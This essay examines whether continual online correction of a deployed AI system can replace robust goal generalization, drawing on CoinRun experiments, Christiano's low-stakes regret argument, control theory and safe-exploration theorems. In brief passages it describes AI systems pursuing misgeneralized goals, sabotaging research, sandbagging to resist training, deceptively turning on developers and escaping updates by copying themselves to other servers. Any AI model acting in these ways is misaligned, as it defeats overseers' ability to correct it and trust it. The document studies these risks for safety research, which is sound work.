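# Can continual online correction substitute for robust goal generalization?

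## The question and the ideas it needs

Developers usually train an AI system before deploying it. Training adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does well on the training data. Once deployed, the system encounters situations that the data did not contain. It may handle these competently but pursue a goal its developers did not intend, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization. One possible remedy is to keep training the system during deployment by monitoring it and updating its parameters when it errs. Whether this can substitute for getting the goal right beforehand depends on how much harm the errors do, whether anyone notices them, and how the updates affect the rest of the system.

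### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, including one in CoinRun. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts parameters to raise a numerical reward. The agent received a reward of 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, enough variety that memorizing a few routes would not have worked. But in every level the coin lay at the far right end, next to a wall.

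The team then moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin too and continued to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not favour one over the other. In a follow-up test, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which suggests that its goal was "move right" rather than "move to the wall".

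Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent reached the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moves or jumps to the right reached it in 55.50%, and the small difference may just come from the agent's better dodging. Someone scoring the agent by results alone would have counted well over half of its runs as successes, even though it was pursuing the wrong goal.

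Langosco and colleagues trained further agents on mixtures of levels and found that goal generalization improved greatly once just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

The 2% figure does not carry over to other tasks, though. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games with the same kind of trap. Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the two goals in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. They also proved why rare exceptions may fail to help. Suppose each level is scored from 0 to 1, and the intended and wrong goals require different behaviour in a share α of training levels. An agent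 that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses nothing on the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training never reaches the best possible score, but stops within some margin ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and which agent training finds depends on the learning method.

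The same team tried a remedy applied before deployment. An automatic adversary searches for levels on which the agent falls far short of the best achievable score, and trains the agent on more of them. With the strongest adversary and an exact calculation of the shortfall, the agents learned the intended goal at every nonzero α tested, down to one level in 100,000. That calculation required solving each maze, and nobody can do the equivalent for most real tasks. When the shortfall was estimated from the agent's own play instead, training with the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the hardest game.

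Deployment changes α without anyone designing an adversary. Levels with the moved coin occur in ordinary use, and each one is a potential training example, which is why correcting a deployed system is attractive. The 2% result supports this approach less than it appears to, because those agents saw the mixed levels as part of their training. The experiment did not test whether an agent that had already learned to run right could be corrected.

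### Wrong goals and lost skills

*Robust goal generalization* means pursuing the intended goal in situations unlike those seen in training, before getting any feedback on them. If an agent goes for the moved coin only after an update, the update corrected it and its goal did not generalize.

A system can also fail in a new situation because its skills break down. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the bot from one penalty to the next. It scored well below zero, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have scored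 0 or 1, so a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that has stopped working.

Under their definition of goal misgeneralization, the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They count a system as capable if a little tuning would make it do the task well, though they stress that this criterion is provisional. So on this definition, a small repair always exists. Whether online correction works then depends on whether the right feedback arrives in time and what else the repair changes.

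### What counts as online correction

*Online correction* means repeatedly updating a deployed system's parameters from feedback on its behaviour. The system acts, someone or something judges the result, an update changes the parameters, and the cycle repeats. The *update delay* is the number of decisions the system makes between an error and the update that responds to it. A model that answers a million requests a day and is updated weekly has a delay of up to seven million decisions.

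Three neighbouring practices are easy to confuse with it:

- One-off training ends before deployment. A company that retrains once, after a bad incident, has gone round the loop a single time.
- Blocking stops a bad action before it takes effect, for instance with a filter or a human who must approve each payment. It can prevent the first error, which online correction by definition cannot, but it leaves the system's tendency to err where it was.
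- Notes in a model's context, the text it has in front of it when it answers, can change its behaviour while its parameters stay fixed. The effect lasts as long as the notes do, and it depends on the model already responding well to them. The sphere agent had its own falling score among its observations and kept following the bot.

Continual training does not prevent goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues tested this with an agent that learned continuously while chopping trees for reward, in a small world where trees grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly every tree, and reward stayed near zero for a long stretch before it learned to chop sparingly. The agent's training data at any moment was its experience so far, so each new decision tested how well it generalized.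 Continual learning did eventually correct the goal, but in this world the trees could grow back.

The closest thing to a correction experiment in CoinRun is the second half of the study by Armstrong and colleagues, who were testing their company's proprietary method. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and got no reward information from them. The method then produced two candidate goals, and a person picked the right one by comparing two pictures. After 100,000 more training steps, a two-thousandth of the original training, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of test levels. That is a large gain from one bit of human feedback, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The person's job was also unusually easy, because the method had already narrowed the problem to two goals.

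### Three readings of "substitute"

The claim that online correction can substitute for robust goal generalization may mean any of three things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

*Full replacement* is the boldest version. On this view, it doesn't matter how the goal generalizes at first, because updates will fix whatever goes wrong. The CoinRun agent could be deployed while it still runs past coins, then be corrected when people complain.

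*A lower bar* is the claim that the goal still has to generalize when correction is available, but not as well. For example, developers might accept an agent that misjudges one new situation in twenty, where without correction they would have insisted on at most one in a thousand.

*Maintenance* asks the least of correction. The goal generalizes well at deployment, and updates keep it that way as the world changes.

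A rough sum shows how they differ. Suppose a system meets N new kinds of situation and gets the goal wrong in a share p of them. Each wrong kind persists for about d decisions, the update delay, and each wrong decision does harm c. The total harm is then roughly

N × p × d × c.

Full replacement allows p to be close to 1 but requires d × c to be tiny. The lower bar lets one factor compensate for another, so halving the delay helps as much as halving p. Under maintenance, p starts small and the updates only have to keep it from rising.

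The sum depends on four assumptions. The harm c must be bounded, as it is in the low-stakes setting, where a few decisions cannot do much damage. Errors must show up in the feedback, or d has no limit. The loop of error and update must settle rather than overshoot. And each update must fix its own error without breaking something else. If the first assumption fails, so does full replacement, since the system will face its worst situation before it has been corrected. Maintenance might still work, because in that case the system gets most first encounters right.

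### Some vocabulary from control engineering

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that builds controllers which learn while they operate. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces seven decades of the field. Researchers have proved that such learning stays stable under certain conditions, but some adaptive controllers have failed, including some that ran well for a long time and then suddenly became unstable.

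Cruise control in a car illustrates the terms. The *plant* is the system being controlled, here the car. The *controller* sets how much fuel the engine gets. The *reference signal* is the desired value, here the speed the driver has chosen. *Feedback* means the measured speed goes back to the controller, which acts on the gap between it and the reference. In their control textbook, Åström and Murray plot what happens when the driver raises the chosen speed from 25 to 30 metres per second. Cars weighing from 1,000 to 3,000 kilograms all reach the new speed in about five seconds with the same controller and settings.

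Feedback can also cause trouble that was not there before, such as oscillation or runaway behaviour, and delay is a common reason. Take a bare-bones speed controller that acts once a second and changes the speed by g times the error it has measured. With a fresh reading each time, the error after one second is (1 − g) times what it was. For g = 1.2, a car that is 10 km/h too slow is next 2 km/h too fast, then 0.4 too slow, and the error dies out. Now let each correction use the reading from one second earlier:

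e(t+1) = e(t) − g × e(t−1)

Starting from a steady error of 10, the same g produces errors of −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9, −10.1 and −25.5, and the swings keep growing. With fresh readings, any g between 0 and 2 brings the error to zero, but a one-second delay cuts that range in half.

Engineers determine this from the system's *poles*. After a disturbance, the response of a simple (linear) system is a sum of patterns, and each step multiplies each pattern by a fixed number, its pole. A pattern fades if its pole is smaller than 1 in size (*stable*) and grows if its pole is larger than 1 (*unstable*). With fresh readings, the speed controller has one pole, at −0.2. With the delay, it has a pair of poles of size 1.10, so the swings grow by about 10% a second. In systems that run continuously, a pattern with pole p follows e^(pt), so a pole is stable if its real part is negative.

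*Phase lag* is delay measured as part of a cycle. A one-second delay is a tenth of a cycle, or 36 degrees, for a swing that takes ten seconds, and half a cycle, or 180 degrees, for a swing that takes two seconds. At half a cycle, the error has changed sign by the time the correction arrives, so the correction makes it worse. A delay that is harmless for slow changes can therefore be dangerous for fast ones. Heating systems also lag, so a good thermostat turns the heater off a little before the room reaches the set temperature, as Åström and Murray note.

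All of this concerns a *fixed controller*, whose settings stay as the engineer left them. An *adaptive controller* has a second loop around the first. It monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve that performance, according to a 1957 definition that Annaswamy and Fradkov cite. In the example, it would change g while the car was moving. A language model that rewrites an answer after a user complains uses feedback as a fixed controller does. Online correction is the second loop. The model is the controller, the people and software it acts on are the plant, and the learning rate acts as the *adaptation gain*, which sets how strongly each observed error changes the parameters.

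The comparison is weakest for the reference signal. A cruise control stores the desired speed as a number and can subtract the measured speed from it many times a second. No such number exists for an AI system's goal, so a person or another model has to judge what the system did, and that judgement can be late or wrong.

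## The case for correcting errors as they appear

*Low Stakes Alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021), gives the most developed argument for online correction. The argument applies when any small number of an AI system's decisions matters little, so that only its average behaviour over a long period is important. When the world changes, the system may behave badly until its developers have trained it on enough of the new cases. Because each bad decision does little harm, the total harm before the system adapts is also small. Developers then don't have to anticipate tricky situations, though they still have to score the system's decisions when such situations arise.

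### What "low stakes" means

Suppose the system makes T decisions in a row and produces an output y at step t. Christiano defines U[t](y) as the expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes) if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. If the system answers a shop's email, U[t] for a rude reply includes the effects of the customer's angry answer the next morning and of a customer leaving a year later. It excludes any further rude replies, because each of those is a later decision with its own score.

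The stakes bound ρ is the most that the choice of a single output can change U[t]. The update delay k means that developers can train on everything up to step t before the system makes decision t + k. With k = 1, the system learns from each decision before it makes the next. The product ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining can correct it. A setting is low-stakes when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. This condition excludes any system that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.

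The target is for total utility to fall short of what an equally capable aligned model would achieve by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). Since √T grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero the longer the system runs.

### Adding up the errors

The argument has to divide the total shortfall among individual decisions, even though early decisions affect later ones. For a system that makes only three decisions, we can compare four histories. In the first, an aligned model makes all three decisions. In the second, the actual system makes the first decision and the aligned model makes the other two. In the third, the actual system makes the first two, and in the fourth it makes all three. Each history differs from the previous one only in who makes one decision, with the aligned model making all later decisions,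 and U[t] measures exactly this difference. The gap between the first and last histories is therefore the sum of three single-decision gaps, and the same reasoning holds for any number of decisions T.

The remaining task is to keep that sum small. Online learning theory, which studies learners that make a decision, see their loss and update, has a result of the right form about *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of a comparison policy, usually the best fixed one in hindsight. Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, go through the standard proof for gradient descent, which moves parameters a small step downhill on the loss. They assume that the parameters stay in a region of diameter D, that the loss's slope never exceeds G, and that each loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys in which to get stuck.

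The proof tracks the squared distance between the learner's parameters and the best fixed ones. Call the step size η. Because the loss is convex, a step downhill reduces the squared distance by at least 2η times the learner's excess loss on that decision, apart from an overshoot of at most η²G². Rearranged, this gives

excess loss ≤ (fall in squared distance) / 2η + ηG²/2.

Over T decisions the falls cannot total more than D², so

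regret ≤ D²/2η + ηG²T/2.

A small step size increases the first term and a large one increases the second. Setting η = D/(G√T) balances them and gives a regret of at most DG√T. Gibson and Acharya instead shrink the step size in proportion to 1/√t, which removes the need to know T in advance and gives a bound of 1.5 × DG√T. With either choice, a serious mistake moves the parameters towards better ones, and because they can only move a limited distance closer, the serious mistakes eventually stop.

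The proof does not require future losses to resemble past ones. It holds even if an adversary chooses them, so the argument can claim to cover distribution shift. Comparing the learner with a single fixed policy suits goal misgeneralization rather well, though it might look like a low standard in a changing world. In CoinRun, for example, a fixed policy of going for the coin does well both before and after the coin moves. Christiano instead compares the model with an aligned version that changes as the model does. He expects similar methods to cover that case, and would also accept a comparison with the most competent aligned model at the end of training.

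### What delay costs

Ignoring constants, if ρ = 1 and T = 10,000, the worst possible total loss is 10,000. The bound is 100 when k = 1, or 1% of the worst case, and rises to 5,000, or half the worst case, when k = 50.

In general, ρk√T is smaller than the worst case ρT only once T exceeds k². For the model with a million requests a day and weekly updates (k = 7 million), T exceeds k² only after about 49 trillion decisions, or 134,000 years of requests.

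We can tighten the bound by treating each block of k decisions as one large decision with stakes ρk. There are T/k such blocks, so the same proof gives ρk√(T/k), which equals ρ√(kT). For k = 50, that is about 707 instead of 5,000. For the model with weekly updates, the bound falls to 14% of the worst case after one year, which still allows many bad answers but is at least informative.

The block trick is close to optimal in the worst case. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) proves that an adversary can force regret of this order on any algorithm by repeating each loss for as long as the delay lasts, so that the learner repeats each mistake until the feedback arrives. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), Joulani, György and Szepesvári found that delay multiplies regret when an adversary picks the losses, but only adds to it when the losses come from a fixed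 random source. Online correction is supposed to help when situations change, so a fixed source is not a safe assumption.

The bound also limits only total regret. A regret of 100 could come from 100 of the worst possible decisions in a row, all on the day the coins move. The shrinking step size makes such a run of errors more likely late in deployment. After a million decisions, a step proportional to 1/√t is a thousandth of its original size, so crossing the whole parameter region takes about a thousand updates even at the steepest slope. Anyone using correction to maintain a system through years of slow change would probably keep the step size larger and accept a weaker guarantee.

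### Neural networks and imperfect scores

The proof does not apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Christiano concedes this and offers a heuristic argument in reply. If gradient descent cannot find the best parameters, that hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the sensible comparison is with the best model that training can reach. Any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why the aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thinks roughly the same explanation would support a regret bound. He says the experiments he knew of were consistent with this view and that he would change his mind if others were not.

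That argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the "not much harder to find" assumption. A system with a misgeneralized goal starts from parameters that already produce the wrong behaviour competently, and reaching the right goal from there may take more training than starting from scratch. The corrected CoinRun agent of Armstrong and colleagues still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, although it had little extra training. One commenter on Christiano's post had a different worry, that a bound relative to the best learnable model does not show that the system does better than whatever people would have used instead, such as human staff.

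The premise about scoring is harder to defend. The argument starts by assuming a perfect objective, meaning that developers can compute U[t] exactly. Nobody can do this, partly because some consequences take years to appear. Christiano therefore lowers the standard to doing as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people believe at the time. This accounts for bad luck and late information, but it doesn't help when the people scoring the system are systematically wrong.

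Another commenter objected that the low-stakes setting leaves more of the generalization problem unsolved than it seems to. The model no longer has to generalize far, because it has time to adjust to each new situation. But the training signal has to be correct in every new situation, so the signal has to generalize instead. If the email system receives a kind of complaint the shop has never handled, for example, someone still has to know what a good answer is.

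Christiano largely grants the point in his post. He writes that he avoided defining his problem as "find a good objective" partly because doing so might have led him to assume that models generalize correctly from questions people can evaluate to questions people can't. He regards getting models to generalize this way as a core difficulty. Moving the difficulty from the model to its supervisors is still some progress, since supervisors can look at one case at a time, after the fact, and ask for help. However, careful scoring takes time, which adds to k.

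None of this refutes what Christiano claims, because he offers low-stakes alignment as a subproblem. He splits alignment roughly into low-stakes settings and the handling of catastrophes, and starts with low stakes, which he can define. This subproblem is no harder than the full problem, so anyone who gets stuck on it would have got stuck anyway. He also doesn't regard low-stakes settings as safe, because even in a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps, AI systems could make things steadily worse if people did not understand the steps.

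The UK AI Security Institute has since used the argument in a proposal for a realistic deployment. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. Two copies of the model debate whether each action and answer is right, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and the company retrains the model on the results every k steps.

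Buhl and colleagues use Christiano's bound to argue that this retraining would keep the error rate from rising during deployment. They rely on debate training before deployment to lower the rate first. Their argument also requires human judgement without large systematic errors, and evidence that the model is not avoiding high-reward strategies to prevent training from reinforcing them. They do not yet know how to get that evidence, and they do not think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument of this kind. Where a few errors could do great harm, they do not rely on online training and instead call for guarantees about behaviour in advance.

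### Inputs that depend on the learner

Control engineers have a more basic objection to regret proofs. Gibson and Acharya point out that online learning usually assumes that the inputs stay within fixed limits and do not depend on the learner's earlier parameters. Both assumptions are plausible for a program that predicts tomorrow's rainfall, since the forecast does not affect the weather. But a controller's inputs are the states of the plant, which depend on the controller's earlier actions. If it controls the plant badly, the states can grow without limit, and so can the slopes, which the regret proof assumed were at most G. Adaptive control therefore requires a proof that the signals stay bounded.

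*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) gives an example of how badly this can go. A controller must bring a number y from 1 to zero. At each step it applies an input u, and as long as y is more than a quarter away from zero, the next value of y is u. The only unknown in the controller's model is the location of a narrow zone where the system would subtract up to 2y from the input. The zone is at zero, but the controller's estimate puts it at the current value of y. The model therefore predicts that the next value will be u − 2y, and the controller applies u = 2y to reach zero. Because the zone isn't there, nothing is subtracted and y doubles.

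At the next step the controller moves the zone to the new value and makes the same mistake. After ten steps y is 1,024. Yet at every step the model fits all past data exactly, because no earlier value of y was close enough to the supposed zone to contradict it. Each error moves the system to a state where its past data doesn't help, and it errs again.

The controller's prediction errors double along with y, so its regret is not low. In this case, a good fit to past data did not lead to low regret. When low regret can be established for the whole loop, stability often follows. In *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022) proved that for linear systems with linear feedback rules, regret that grows no faster than linearly implies stability. Li proves a related result for a broad class of nonlinear systems, including ones whose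 models are neural networks. One of Li's conditions is that the parameter estimates stay within a bounded set chosen in advance, which the runaway controller would have violated.

U[t] already handles the dependence on the learner quite well. It counts everything that follows from an output, including any strange situation it leads to, and the sum over histories stays exact however much early decisions shape later inputs. An output that leads the system into a dangerous situation gets a low score immediately, if someone can compute the score. In practice, supervisors see what happened with the actual system still in charge, whereas U[t] measures what would have happened if an aligned system had taken over.

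Christiano's argument assumes boundedness in the form of ρ. In Li's example, an aligned controller could bring y from 1,024 to zero in one step, while the actual controller sends it to 2,048. The gap between the two outcomes doubles with each decision, so no fixed ρ can bound it. The low-stakes assumption excludes such a system by definition. For a real deployment, someone would have to show that ρ stays small in every situation the system might bring about, including those that follow a run of uncorrected errors.

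The same assumption explains why delay looks much less harmful in Christiano's bound than in control engineering. In the cruise-control example, a one-second delay turned a shrinking error into a growing one. Delay in a regret bound multiplies the loss but can't make it grow uncontrollably, because the assumptions already limit the loss from each decision.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

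An older result shows what correction can achieve when the learner does influence its inputs. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a person driving a car. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) begins with the usual approach, which trains only on situations the expert got into. Suppose the program errs with probability ε per step in those situations, and each step costs at most 1. Its first error may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it may err at every remaining step. Over T steps, the expected extra cost can reach T²ε, which is 10 when ε = 0.001 and T = 100.

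Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the program drive. The expert then labels each situation the program reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the program trains on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the program's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 3 and the same numbers as before, this bound is 0.3. The proof replaces the expert's decisions with the program's one at a time, much as Christiano's does, and u has the same role as ρ.

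The improvement depends on u. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A program trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were all alike and contained no mistakes to recover from. DAgger collected one lap per round, and after 15 rounds its program never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before an obstacle. Programs trained only on its play got stuck against obstacles, a position the expert was never in. With DAgger, Mario learned to get unstuck and travelled an average of 3,030 units in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

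This is good evidence that feedback on a system's own errors teaches it things that more examples of good behaviour do not. It is somewhat weaker evidence for online correction. The expert supplied the right action for every situation, which is far more information than a complaint or a thumbs-down gives. The game put the kart back on the track after each fall, so u stayed small. DAgger also stops correcting at the end of training, when it picks the best program from all the rounds and freezes it. The errors happened in training, and the same procedure could be used to get behaviour right before deployment.

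### Steering like a rocket

A looser argument for correction, which concerns AI systems that go on learning after deployment or help improve themselves, is based on an analogy with spaceflight. A spacecraft bound for Mars measures its deviation from the planned course and corrects it along the way, so the launch only has to be roughly right. Without these corrections, turbulence and small variations in thrust would throw even a perfectly aimed rocket off by millions of kilometres, and physicists might conclude that the trip was impossible. On this view, searching for exactly the right values to build into an AI system before it starts changing is like searching for a perfect launch angle.

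Proponents name four things that alignment would need if it were to work this way:

- Sensors that detect misalignment, such as frequent evaluations and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.
- Actuators that push the model back, such as further training or direct edits to its internal activity. They can be crude, but they must at least push in the right direction.
- A target, together with a way to measure the distance from it.
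- Short delays between a deviation and the response. AI has an advantage over rocketry here, because developers may be able to pause a model between rounds of change while they test it.

The list is sensible, but the target is the weak point, as the reference signal was in the cruise control comparison. The argument's proponents list how to define a target among the open questions. Developers can measure stand-ins, such as the share of test questions on which a model behaves well, but feedback drives only the measured error to zero. If a car's speedometer reads 10% low, cruise control set to 100 km/h will hold the car at about 111, and a faster controller will only get it to that speed sooner. Christiano's argument also depends on correct measurement, since his bound assumes that someone can score each decision correctly.

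The rocket argument also depends on a better starting point than the comparison suggests. A rocket that starts out pointing at the ground crashes before its thrusters can correct its course, so the proposal begins with a model that is already well aligned and willing to accept correction. This is an argument for maintaining alignment, perhaps with a somewhat lower bar for how aligned the model must be at the start.

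## Errors that cannot be undone

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argues that learning online makes a wrong goal no less likely than the same amount of ordinary training would. When a system that learns online acts at step n + 1, it is like a system that was trained for n steps and is taking its first action after deployment. In both cases, past situations shaped the goal, which must now generalize to a new one. The main difference Hubinger sees is that people usually think of training as happening in a closed environment and deployment outside one, which makes learning during deployment more dangerous.

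Hubinger argues that a later update can't fix a catastrophic act, because such an act is by definition one that nobody can recover from. He is responding to the objection that the next update will fix whatever goes wrong at step n + 1.

Shah and colleagues likewise argue that the distinction between training and testing is not crucial. If the trees in their tree-chopping world never grew back once all were gone, the agent could have kept learning forever without recovering. They add that a system might escape correction, for instance by running a copy of itself on a server the updates don't reach.

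### How much the objection proves

The objection shows that correction gives no protection during the update delay, when the system is still running on its old parameters. But it does not show that most errors are unrecoverable. For example, an agent that runs past a coin it was supposed to collect loses only one game.

The updates can still be useful. The n steps of experience come from deployment, so they include kinds of situations that the original training data lacked. If the system and its surroundings have survived that long, the goal at step n + 1 may well be better than the goal at step 1.

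Suppose each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unrecoverable error, and the system makes 100,000 decisions between updates. The chance of at least one such error is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

Updating the system every 1,000 decisions cuts the chance of an irreversible error between updates to about 1%. But 100,000 decisions contain 100 such intervals, so if the updates don't lower the risk per decision, the total chance is still 63%. More frequent updates help only if the system makes recoverable errors first and someone learns from them.

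To see how much this could help, suppose the system errs once in 1,000 decisions and one error in 100 is unrecoverable, so the chance of an unrecoverable error is 1 in 100,000 per decision, as before. Suppose also that the first error leads to an update that fixes the problem completely. The middle column below gives the chance of an unrecoverable error before the fix. The last column gives the same chance if backups, spending limits and similar measures make all but one error in 10,000 recoverable.

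| Decisions between the first error and the fix | 1 in 100 errors unrecoverable | 1 in 10,000 errors unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 64% | 1% |

Shortening the delay greatly reduces the risk in the middle column, but can't bring it below 1%, because the first error may be unrecoverable. Making actions reversible lowers that minimum as well.

These figures depend on the small errors having the same cause as the large ones, and on someone noticing the small ones. Hubinger accepts that online learning might make it harder for a deceptive model to turn against its developers, but he doesn't think delaying this is necessarily good. If such a model misbehaved early and in recoverable ways, its developers would at least get a warning.

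### Learning where some actions are traps

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the basic difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can tell which is which only by trying one. If the rewards are 1 and 0, an agent that chooses wrongly at the first step loses T − 1 in reward over T steps. In Christiano's argument, the stakes bound ρ would then be about as large as the total future reward, so his regret bound would guarantee nothing.

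Some definitions of regret don't count this loss because they compare the agent with an ideal policy only in the situations the agent actually reached. Every action in Hell is equally good, so an agent that falls in at the first step adds no regret after that.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even a forgiving standard of learning leads to disaster. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment with computable probabilities, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value achievable from its current position. Value means expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The standard is forgiving because an agent in a trap can meet it by doing as well as is possible from inside the trap.

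Their theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. Under that assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability, and inaccessible otherwise. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, a loss that Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents that approach optimal value only on average over time.

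The proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying every plan. If it gave up on one after n attempts, its experience would still fit a world in which attempt n + 1 brings maximal reward forever, and it has to do well in that world too. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving m attempts is at most (1 − ε)^m, which approaches zero as m grows. The paper includes one author's memory of wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

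Few deployed systems need to be optimal in every computable world, and an agent that accepts less can stop exploring. But the theorem still counts against replacing robust goal generalization entirely with online correction, because an agent can't both learn from its own experience what is best in whatever environment it is in and avoid every trap.

One remedy is to let a mentor do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that its probability of deferring falls to zero and that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that the agent's starting beliefs give some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy, and that rewards beyond a bounded horizon have little weight. They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with permanent traps,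 using a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves.

This makes only Mentee's exploration safe. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee could still be destroyed if it generalizes poorly when acting on its own judgement.

### Asking before acting

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when an agent can avoid catastrophe with only occasional help from a mentor. In the paper, μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these probabilities over T steps gives the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. The agent never sees the probabilities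 and learns only by asking what the mentor would do.

Their central assumption is *local generalization*. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for some constant L and every other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

In other words, advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

The first result is that, even with this assumption, the agent's worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as T grows if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. In some cases, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another.

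For example, suppose an agent makes a million decisions across 10,000 sections and can ask 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, and there it can only guess. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The positive result adds a restriction on the mentor. The mentor's policy must belong to a class the agent knows, and this class must be simple enough to learn. One way to satisfy this is a finite Littlestone dimension d, a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn when an adversary picks the inputs. The other is a finite VC dimension d, a less demanding measure, together with inputs that are σ-smooth, meaning that no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. With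 two possible actions and situations described by n numbers, the 2024 algorithm achieves

expected regret of order (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

expected questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ),

where D is the largest distance between any two situations the agent meets. In the Littlestone case, σ drops out. Both the regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero, and a further theorem extends the result to more than two actions.

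The algorithm keeps a set of weighted candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers. At each step it picks a policy and compares the current situation with earlier ones in which the mentor chose the action this policy recommends. If none is close enough, it queries the mentor. It also queries the mentor occasionally at random to keep the weights accurate.

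The 2025 follow-up covers agents that must also earn reward, in worlds where actions determine what happens next, some moves are irreversible and nobody resets anything. Regret now compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's summed shortfall in safety probability is at most R in all such problems, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1) × R. Under the same kinds of assumption as before, they obtain for σ-smooth inputs

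regret of order L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ),

questions of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]),

where E[Dⁿ] is the expected value of Dⁿ. As far as they know, this is the first guarantee of its kind for worlds with infinitely many states.

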